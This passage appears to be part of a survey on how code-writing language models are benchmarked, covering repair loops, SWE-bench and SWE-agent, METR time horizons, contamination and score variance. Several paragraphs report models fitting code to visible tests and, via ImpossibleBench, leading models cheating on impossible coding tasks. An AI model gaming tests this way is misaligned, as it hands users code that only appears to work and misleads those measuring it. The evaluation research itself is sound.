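Sometimes a model returns the same program. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *RLEF* that Meta's Llama 3.1 models often did this even when the feedback pointed out the errors. Other models keep making new errors or repeating old ones. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) describes how Llama 4 Maverick's five attempts at one HumanEval problem ended in a wrong output, an undefined name, two more wrong outputs and a program that ran out of time. Some programs never get fixed, like GPT-3.5's minimax player in the Java study.

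*Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports that the benefit of further repair attempts falls roughly exponentially, and was close to zero by the third attempt for GPT-4 Turbo. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) proposes starting from scratch at that point, much as ChatRepair does.

A model can also fit its code to the tests it sees, which is easier when the feedback includes the expected output. Keeping some tests hidden can guard against this, and Chen, Lin and colleagues did so for MBPP but not for translation. Olausson and colleagues also used the same tests for feedback and grading. Any such fitting would have favoured repair when they compared it with writing fresh programs, because the fresh programs were written without test results.

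*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can complete only by cheating. Leading models of the time frequently cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more often.

Finally, the feedback can be wrong, as with the misleading complaint about the power function. Tests that a model writes for itself are a common source of false complaints. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had each model write ten tests per problem and then repair any program that failed one. The table shows HumanEval scores after two rounds of repair in which the models received full details of the failed tests.

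| | First answer | After repair with HumanEval's tests | After repair with the model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5% | 97.6% | 87.2% |

About 90% of GPT-4o's tests had the right expected output, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests were entirely right. Out of 100 problems, it would solve about 92 at the first attempt, leaving only eight faulty programs for the tests to catch. If wrong tests were equally common on all problems, about 38 of the 92 correct programs would fail at least one test. The model mostly avoided breaking correct programs in response to wrong tests, or its score would have fallen much further.

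On harder contest problems, more of the reported failures were real errors, and GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 48.0%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's still fell. Chen, Tao and colleagues got better results by showing the models how the variables changed as the program ran, without giving them an expected output that might be wrong.

People give bad advice too. *XYEval* (2026) adds plausible but misleading suggestions to bug reports and finds that coding agents follow them. According to Jiang and colleagues, most benchmarks for agents reward successful fixes but don't measure whether an agent can leave code alone.

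### Models trained to use feedback

As far as is known, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no special training in using feedback to repair code over several attempts. Gehring and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to do this. The model had three attempts at a contest problem and saw test results after each failure. It earned a reward of 1 if its final program passed all the tests, including hidden ones, and −1 if it didn't. The table compares three programs written from scratch with a loop of up to three attempts, both on new problems. In both cases only one program counted.

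| | Fresh programs | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

The repair loop added almost nothing at an equal budget before training, but ten points afterwards. To check that the trained model was using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced that feedback with test results from an unrelated problem, and the model repaired far fewer programs.

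Models trained to reason before they answer seem to benefit as well. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini kept improving over several attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which don't reason this way, often stopped improving after one or two.

*A-ProS* (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the same loop, with other models as critics, on 167 problems from the world finals of a university programming contest. The reported gains imply that GPT-4 solved about 15 problems at first and 31 to 38 after feedback, while GPT-5 went from about 39 to between 85 and 90. GPT-5 therefore repaired 36% to 40% of its initial failures, and GPT-4 only 11% to 15%. The paper concludes that weaker models benefit disproportionately, but it bases this on the percentage increase in each model's score, which was up to 153% for GPT-4 and at most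 131% for GPT-5.

Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on HumanEval, and up to four repairs raised their scores by 5 to 17 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, but not all of its gain came from better debugging, since its first score was low partly because the software had trouble extracting code from its answers. Together, the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, compared with 45% of wrong outputs. Undefined names are easier to repair because the error message gives the name, which practically identifies the fault, while the model still has to diagnose a wrong output.

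Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh answers for four of the models. Repair did better for two, equally well for one and worse for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The differences were only a few points, and the fresh answers used a higher temperature, so this is weak evidence that repair has become the better choice with newer models. For very small models, it may still be better to start over. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that real feedback was no better than a placebo. The two smallest models did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh.

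The limit of two or three useful attempts may also depend on the task. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), models had to repair software that failed to build, meaning the computer couldn't turn its source code into a working program. GPT-5 mini succeeded 15% of the time after one round, 20% after two and 29% after three, so the third round helped more than the second. A build often stops at the first serious error, and fixing that error can reveal the next one, which more first attempts would not have shown.

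## Resolving issues in whole code repositories

Most of the debugging tests so far gave the model the faulty function, and sometimes the faulty line. A programmer who receives a bug report for a large project first has to find the fault among thousands of files. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark based on this job.

### From a bug report to a test result

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose code changes in pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept the 11,407 that resolved an issue, added or changed tests, and were accepted by the project. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from Django,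 a framework for building websites.

Each task works like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and code from the project as it stood before the fix. It doesn't see the tests.
2. It writes a patch, a short file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.
3. Software restores the old version of the project, adds the developers' tests and applies the patch.
4. The issue counts as resolved if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. The median task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second.

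One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Its `subplots` function has a setting called `sharey`, which makes several charts use the same vertical scale. A user wrote `sharey=1`, expecting 1 to mean "true" as it often does in Python, and got an error. Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, received the file that needed changing. Slightly simplified and reduced to the part about `sharey`, its patch was:

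```diff
--- a/lib/matplotlib/gridspec.py
+++ b/lib/matplotlib/gridspec.py
@@ -281,2 +281,2 @@
-        if isinstance(sharey, bool):
+        if isinstance(sharey, bool) or sharey in (0, 1):
             sharey = "all" if sharey else "none"
```

The first two lines name the file, and the third gives the position and length of the passage. The minus sign marks the old line, which accepted only `True` and `False`, and the plus sign marks its replacement. The change made the failing test for shared axes pass, and 39 other tests still passed, so Claude 2 had resolved the issue.

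The developers had instead written `if not isinstance(sharey, str)`, which accepts anything that isn't text. Given `sharey=2`, Claude 2's version reports an error, while the developers' version treats the value as "true". Both versions pass the tests.

In another case, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this work tried to fix an issue in Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation. The model edited the right function but made it behave as if a certain setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that switched the setting off.

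### The first scores

An average project in SWE-bench has 438,000 lines of code, far more than either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 could accept as input. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a keyword search called BM25, which ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives more weight to rare words. They included as many of the top files in the prompt as would fit. For comparison, they also gave the models only the files that the developers had edited, and then only the edited lines with 15 lines on either side.

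| Code in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files found by keyword search | 0.17% | 0% (of 574 tasks) | 1.96% |
| Files the developers edited | 0.52% | 1.74% (of 574 tasks) | 4.80% |
| Only the edited lines and their surroundings | 1.09% | 3.40% | 5.93% |

With keyword search, GPT-3.5 resolved four issues out of 2,294. GPT-4 resolved none, but for budget reasons it attempted only a random quarter of the issues, so its true rate could have been as high as 0.5%.

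With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found all the files that needed editing in about 40% of tasks and none of them in almost half. A model was very unlikely to write a correct patch without the files it needed to edit.

The context window was another limit. Even when the prompt contained only the files that the developers had edited, it fitted into GPT-3.5's window for 58% of the tasks and into GPT-4's for 84%. Tasks that didn't fit counted as failures. The models also did worse with more text, so a larger window alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22% when the prompt limit rose from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, although the longer prompts contained the right files more often. Cutting the files down to the edited lines roughly doubled the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly because more tasks then fitted and partly because the excerpts showed where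 the fault was.

Many patches were also malformed. If a patch gives the wrong line count or misquotes a line it is meant to replace, the software can't apply it. With keyword search, only 604 of GPT-3.5's 2,270 patches could be applied, and 363 of those needed automatic repairs first. Only 85 of GPT-4's 573 patches could be applied. Avoiding the patch format did not help Claude 2, whose score fell by more than half when it rewrote entire files instead.

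Memorised fixes don't seem to have helped GPT-4 much. With the correct files in the prompt, it resolved 6 of the 396 issues from before 2022 and 4 of the 178 from 2022 and 2023, which came after its training cutoff.

### SWE-agent

In all of these experiments, the model had one chance to write a patch and couldn't look at other files or run anything. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a scaffold, which is software that lets a model search files, run commands and try again. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the SWE-bench issues with SWE-agent, up from 1.31% with keyword search.

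At each step, the model writes a short thought and one command. SWE-agent runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. The main commands are:

- **Search.** `find_file` looks for a file by name, while `search_dir` and `search_file` look for text. If there are more than 50 results, SWE-agent withholds them and suggests a narrower search.
- **View.** `open` shows up to 100 lines of a file with line numbers, and other commands scroll or jump to a line.
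- **Edit.** `edit 404:407`, followed by new text, replaces lines 404 to 407. A linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it, inspects the result. If it finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong.
- **Run.** The model can start Python programs and use ordinary Linux commands.

GPT-4 Turbo often began by writing a small program that reproduced the bug. It next searched for the relevant code, then mostly alternated between editing and running code. To save space, SWE-agent shortened all but the last five results to one line each. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps. The model no longer had to write patches itself, because the software graded the project's files as the model left them.

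Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time and tested each version on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bugs.

| Version | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
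| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |

The one-at-a-time search, which resembles the search in an ordinary code editor, was worse than no search commands. The model tended to step through every result, which used up its budget or context window. The `edit` command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use Linux commands that gave no sign of whether the change had worked. A difference of three percentage points on 300 tasks is only nine issues. The set of issues that SWE-agent resolved also varied a good deal between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

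An agent with only the Linux command line resolved 11.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 2.67% for keyword search. Just over half of SWE-agent's improvement over keyword search therefore came from letting the model run commands at all, and the rest came from the specially designed commands. SWE-agent's advantage over the bare command line was 7 percentage points when both agents were given a worked example. The paper's introduction gives 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with an example to the other agent without one.

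SWE-agent's better results cost more, at an average of $1.67 per issue resolved on SWE-bench Lite, against $0.13 with keyword search. SWE-agent also left many issues unsolved. About half of the failures were patches that didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, and in nearly a quarter the model got stuck in a series of failed edits.

The scaffold also changed which model scored higher. With keyword search, Claude 3 Opus resolved 3.79% of the issues in the full benchmark, almost three times as many as GPT-4 Turbo. With SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues had developed using GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus resolved 10.46%, fewer than GPT-4 Turbo. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, so a table that lists only model names is incomplete.

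### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Most AI companies then reported their scores on this version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

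The same post explains why OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark. Its engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model failed at least some of the time, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. One issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is a request for diagrams that take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks of this kind but missed this one. Other tests were too broad. For a task in SymPy, a mathematics library, the model is given one bug report, but the tests cover three.

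OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. It used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the developers' fix from a fragment of a Django issue, including the exact condition they had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a third from little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

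Because of these faults, the rise in scores from 81% to 97% is weak evidence of better programming. OpenAI's audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty, so a model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The top score in September 2026 was 97%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible. Either it knew or guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or many of the faults were less serious than the auditors thought.

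Maintainers may also reject a change that passes the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of research by the evaluation group METR, reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Jimenez and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2023. Asked to make scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, accept true-or-false data in one of its models, Claude 2 wrote its own conversion function, while the developers had only added an option to an existing function call.

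OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. When it searched for memorised answers there, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Other successors test work that SWE-bench leaves out. For example, almost a third of SWE-bench's Matplotlib issues include an image, but the models in the original experiments received only a link to it. *CUA-SWE* (2026) sets tasks that combine coding with using graphical programs, and grades the resulting software with tests.

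### Time horizons

It is hard to tell from SWE-bench scores how much models have improved since GPT-4, because the figures for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the latest models come from different subsets and scaffolds, and scores can't exceed 100%. METR uses the time horizon, a measure with no fixed maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Task length here means how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model works.

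METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task several times in a scaffold, and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

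where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

On METR's revised task set, GPT-4's 50% horizon is 4 minutes, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 37 seconds. These two values imply that b is about 0.74. For a task that takes a person an hour, t / h is 15, and the formula gives GPT-4 a 12% chance of success.

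| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | Original |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Revised |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Revised |
| Best public models | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

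The date for GPT-3.5 is eight months before ChatGPT's launch, so METR probably tested an earlier GPT-3.5 model, not the chat model. The last figure is from METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The increase from 4 minutes to 27 hours is about 400-fold, or between eight and nine doublings in 44 months, which is about one every five months. The pace has increased. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019, while Kinniment and colleagues estimate that it is now about 3.6 months.

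### Comparing horizons from different tasks

The factor of 400 is much less precise than it looks, because the two horizons come from different tasks. METR had warned that its revised set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed longer tasks for the newest models. There seems to be no estimate for GPT-4 on those longer tasks. Changing the tasks can change the measured horizon a lot, even for the same model. When METR revised its original set, GPT-4 Turbo's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 4.

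The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the revised set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

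ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such errors ran in opposite directions for GPT-4 and the newest models, the newest models' true horizons could be anywhere from about 75 to 2,100 times as long as GPT-4's. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

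Equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long people took on 228 tasks with how well 26 models did on them. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon lies in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small difference in ability can change the estimate by many minutes. This may be why GPT-4 Turbo's estimate changed so much.

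A model's results can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, which its horizon doesn't show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour horizon refers to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

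Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or security, and a program can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

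## What changes a model's score, and what a score predicts

Researchers can get very different scores for the same model, as OpenAI and Liu et al. did for GPT-4 on HumanEval. Weak unit tests and flawed tasks, covered in earlier sections, make scores unreliable. Even with good tests, a score depends on the model version, the wording of the prompt, whether the training data contained the problems, and chance.

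### Problems the model has seen before

In March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released, Horace He posted on Twitter that the model had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest website Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) cite the post as one reason for their study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*.

As with the lower scores on StackUnseen's recent questions, the model may have memorised solutions to the older problems, or the newer ones may be harder.

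Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the giant*, used human results to check how hard the problems were. They pasted 723 LeetCode problems into ChatGPT, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, and submitted the Python programs to LeetCode's own tests. They then separated the problems into those from before and after September 2021, the models' training cutoff. The table combines their figures for three topics. The last row shows the share of LeetCode users' submissions that passed.

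| | Before the cutoff (469 problems) | After the cutoff (254 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 26% |
| Human submissions | 51% | 45% |

The odds of success fell by a factor of 7.8 for GPT-3.5 and 5.2 for GPT-4, but only 1.3 for people. The pattern also holds within a single difficulty level. On algorithm problems that LeetCode rates as medium, GPT-4's success rate fell from 75% to 30% and GPT-3.5's from 58% to 15%, while the human rate fell from 51% to 45%. The human figures are an imperfect check on difficulty, because users can submit several times or copy a published solution, but slightly harder problems can hardly explain drops as large as the models'. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) also found that ChatGPT did better on LeetCode problems from before its cutoff, in several programming languages.

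Arefin and colleagues then gave the models 673 problems without the worked examples and constraints, such as the maximum size of the input. A model that has memorised a solution doesn't need these details. On the older problems, both models did about as well as with the full text. On the newer ones, they solved between 10% and 19%, compared with 26% for GPT-4 with the full text. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised some solutions and filled in some of the missing details.

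#### Copies on GitHub

Roberts and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memorisation. If a model learns solutions from public code, it should do better on often-copied problems, but only if the copies existed before the training cutoff. The researchers counted GitHub mentions of each of about 8,100 Codeforces problems and estimated how these mentions affected the odds of passing a test, after allowing for the problem's difficulty.

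| | Odds ratio before the cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after the cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

An odds ratio of 1.045 means that each step up a logarithmic scale of mentions raised the odds by 4.5%. For GPT-4, this effect disappeared at the cutoff, which would have no obvious explanation if the newer problems were only harder. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5 because the two intervals overlap.

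The effect is also small. If the scale uses natural logarithms, a problem with 100 times as many mentions had only about 1.2 times the odds. The analysis also appears to treat each test of a program as a separate observation. If it does, the intervals are too narrow, because tests of the same program tend to pass or fail together.

The results from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, are more striking. The answer is usually a single number, which people normally find by writing a program, but Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the number alone. Both models solved some of the older puzzles but none of the 70 or so published after the cutoff. A model that can't run a program may have little chance of solving many of these puzzles unless it has memorized the answer.

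#### Problems with dates

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a cutoff of September 2021, so anything else that changed around then would affect both. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models with different cutoffs. It collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder, and labelled each with its date. Harder problems in a given month should lower every model's score on them, whereas contamination should make each model's score drop at its own cutoff.

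GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, its training cutoff. The scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped on problems published after August 2023, just before the models were released. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable change. The monthly scores are noisy because there were only about 18 LeetCode problems per month, but one DeepSeek model fell from about 60% on the May problems to almost zero on the September ones. No model's score dropped like this on AtCoder problems, perhaps because the training data contained fewer solutions to them.

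In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the Java problems published before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less public code, were low for both periods and barely changed. Harder problems should have lowered the scores in all four languages, although the OCaml and Haskell scores had less room to fall.

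All the LiveCodeBench problems came after the cutoff of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these scores should be largely free of contamination:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125 | 56.8% | 10.8% | 0.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 78.4% | 21.2% | 2.3% | 33.9% |

GPT-4 scored 78.4% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and 76.2% on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with more tests. Jain and colleagues found that other commercial models also scored similarly on both sets, while many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy problems. GPT-4's similar scores suggest that its high HumanEval score wasn't mainly due to memorised solutions, though the two sets may not be equally difficult.

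#### Rewritten problems

Another way to avoid memorised solutions is to change the problems. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval problems in five ways and checked the results by hand. Their collection, EvoEval, has 100 new problems of each kind. The table shows the rewrites of one original problem, counting the vowels in a text, and how the two models did on each kind of problem.

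| Kind of problem | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | Count the vowels | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| Subtle change | Count only lowercase vowels | 70% | 76% |
| Helper function supplied | Count each vowel, given a function that recognises vowels | 64% | 68% |
| Creative | Create an alias, using vowels and consonants | 42% | 66% |
| More difficult | Count vowels, including those on a custom list | 33% | 52% |
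| Two problems combined | List the vowels in planets' names, in order of orbit | 33% | 53% |

The problems in the last two rows are harder, so the large drops there aren't evidence of memorisation. The subtle changes are more informative because they leave the difficulty roughly the same. After these changes, the study's 51 models scored on average 24% lower than on the original versions of the same 100 problems. A model that has learned the usual solution may produce it even when the changed problem needs a slightly different one.

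Xia and colleagues also split each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. They suggest memorisation as a possible reason, but two problems also give a model two chances to fail. If GPT-4 had an 89% chance of solving each half, it would solve both about 79% of the time, which matches the 37 out of 47.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may favour GPT-4, because GPT-4 wrote the new problems and the first version of the reference solutions. The software also had GPT-4 revise a problem until two of GPT-4's solutions agreed, which probably made the descriptions clearer to GPT-4 than to other models.

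Contaminated scores still have some practical use. Arefin and colleagues point out that many users ask about things that programmers discussed online before the training cutoff, so everyday performance should lie between the results for old and new problems. A programmer who needs a standard algorithm can expect results closer to those for old problems, while one with an unusual task can expect results closer to those for new problems.

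### Updates that change the answers

A study repeated on the same problems a few months later can get a different result because the company has changed the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested coding with 50 easy LeetCode problems whose solutions had first appeared in December 2022 or later. They asked for "the code only" and submitted each reply to LeetCode unedited.

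The share of replies that LeetCode accepted fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5. The June versions had added three backticks before and after the code, which a chat window uses to display it in a separate box. LeetCode treated the backticks as part of the program and rejected it. The test could therefore count a correct program as a failure because of its formatting, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the models got worse at programming.

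Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and included scores with the extra text removed:

| | March, as received | June, as received | March, code only | June, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

With the marks removed, GPT-4's programs had improved and GPT-3.5's were about the same. GPT-4's gain was only nine problems out of 50. If the two versions' results were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

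The first result still matters to anyone who connects a model to other software. A program that passed GPT-4's replies straight to Python would have worked about half the time in March and mostly failed in June, while someone using the chat window would have seen a neater answer. The fall from 52% to 10% does not show a loss of programming skill.

A non-programming test in the same paper shows another way to misread such a change. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite (not prime), so it was bound to score about 50%. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

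Some updates change a model's score less. On LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues measured 20.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.6% for the January 2024 version.

### Different code from the same prompt

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt on the same day. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 problems to the model five times and compared the five programs' test outputs. The table shows the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs. The last two collections are mostly contest and interview problems.

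| | Temperature 1 (the default) | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48% | 18% |
| APPS | 51% | 27% |
| CodeContests | 76% | 44% |

This measure is strict, because one program that crashes on every test is enough to put a problem in the table. Ouyang and colleagues compared the HumanEval programs two at a time and found that 67% of the outputs matched.

For 40% of the HumanEval problems, at least one of the five programs passed every test and at least one passed none. Some of this variation may have come from the software that extracted the code, because programs that fail every test often don't run at all. The programs passed only 63% of the tests on average, while Liu and colleagues had found that 69% of GPT-3.5's HumanEval programs passed every test at a similar temperature. The two studies used different prompts and probably different model versions, which may also explain the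 gap.

In theory, the same prompt should always produce the same program at temperature zero. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why it didn't. One hypothesis is rounding, because a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the program depends on that choice. Repair adds further variation. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* found that after several rounds of fixing, ChatGPT's programs could vary in correctness even at temperature zero.

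Randomness affects a single answer much more than the average over a benchmark. On CodeContests, the average share of tests passed was 15% to 16% at all three temperatures that Ouyang and colleagues tried. Randomness is most likely to distort the results of small studies that ask each question once. Of the 76 papers on code generation that the researchers examined, only 21% accounted for this variation.

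#### How much a small sample can show

Suppose a model succeeds on all seven tasks in a study, as GPT-4 did in the Java study if one overlooks the fault it wrongly reported in the set program. If its true success rate is p, and the tasks are independent and equally hard, the probability of seven successes is p^7. To find the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5%:

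p^7 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65

A model that fails more than a third of the time would therefore get a perfect score in about one study out of 20. A study would need 29 successes in 29 tasks to show with the same confidence that the success rate is at least 90%.

For larger tests, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of problems. GPT-4's 76.2% on the 164 problems of HumanEval+ has a margin of about 6.5 percentage points, and halving that would take four times as many problems. Asking each question many times doesn't solve this. It gives a better estimate for those 164 problems, but it can't show how the model would do on others. When two models answer the same problems, researchers can compare them somewhat more precisely, by looking at the problems that only one of them solved.

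### The wording of the prompt

LiveCodeBench includes a test in which the model has to predict what a short program will return. Jain and colleagues ran the same 479 questions with two prompts. One asked for the output directly, and the other asked the model to work through the program step by step first.

| | Output only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301 | 33.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 44.3% | 64.8% |
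| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 39.1% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 beats GPT-4o with the first prompt, but GPT-4o is far ahead with the second. This is likely because an answer given first can't benefit from reasoning that comes later, as with GPT-4's answers about where loops end. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing, probably because its steps were too unreliable to help. The prompts also differed in their number of worked examples (two and one), but this is unlikely to explain a 52-point change.

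Changes that don't affect the task usually matter less. Xia and colleagues also had GPT-4 reword all the HumanEval descriptions without changing their meaning. Models trained to follow instructions did 3.4% worse on average with longer descriptions and 4.0% worse with shorter ones, while models without this training did slightly better. The researchers suspect that the first group had been overfitted to HumanEval's original wording, in which case some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts is due to contamination.

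### Benchmark scores and programmers' work

Even an accurate score could be a poor guide to how much a model helps programmers. In most benchmarks the model works alone from a complete description, whereas a programmer using the model has to explain the task, read the reply, notice mistakes and fit the code into a larger program.

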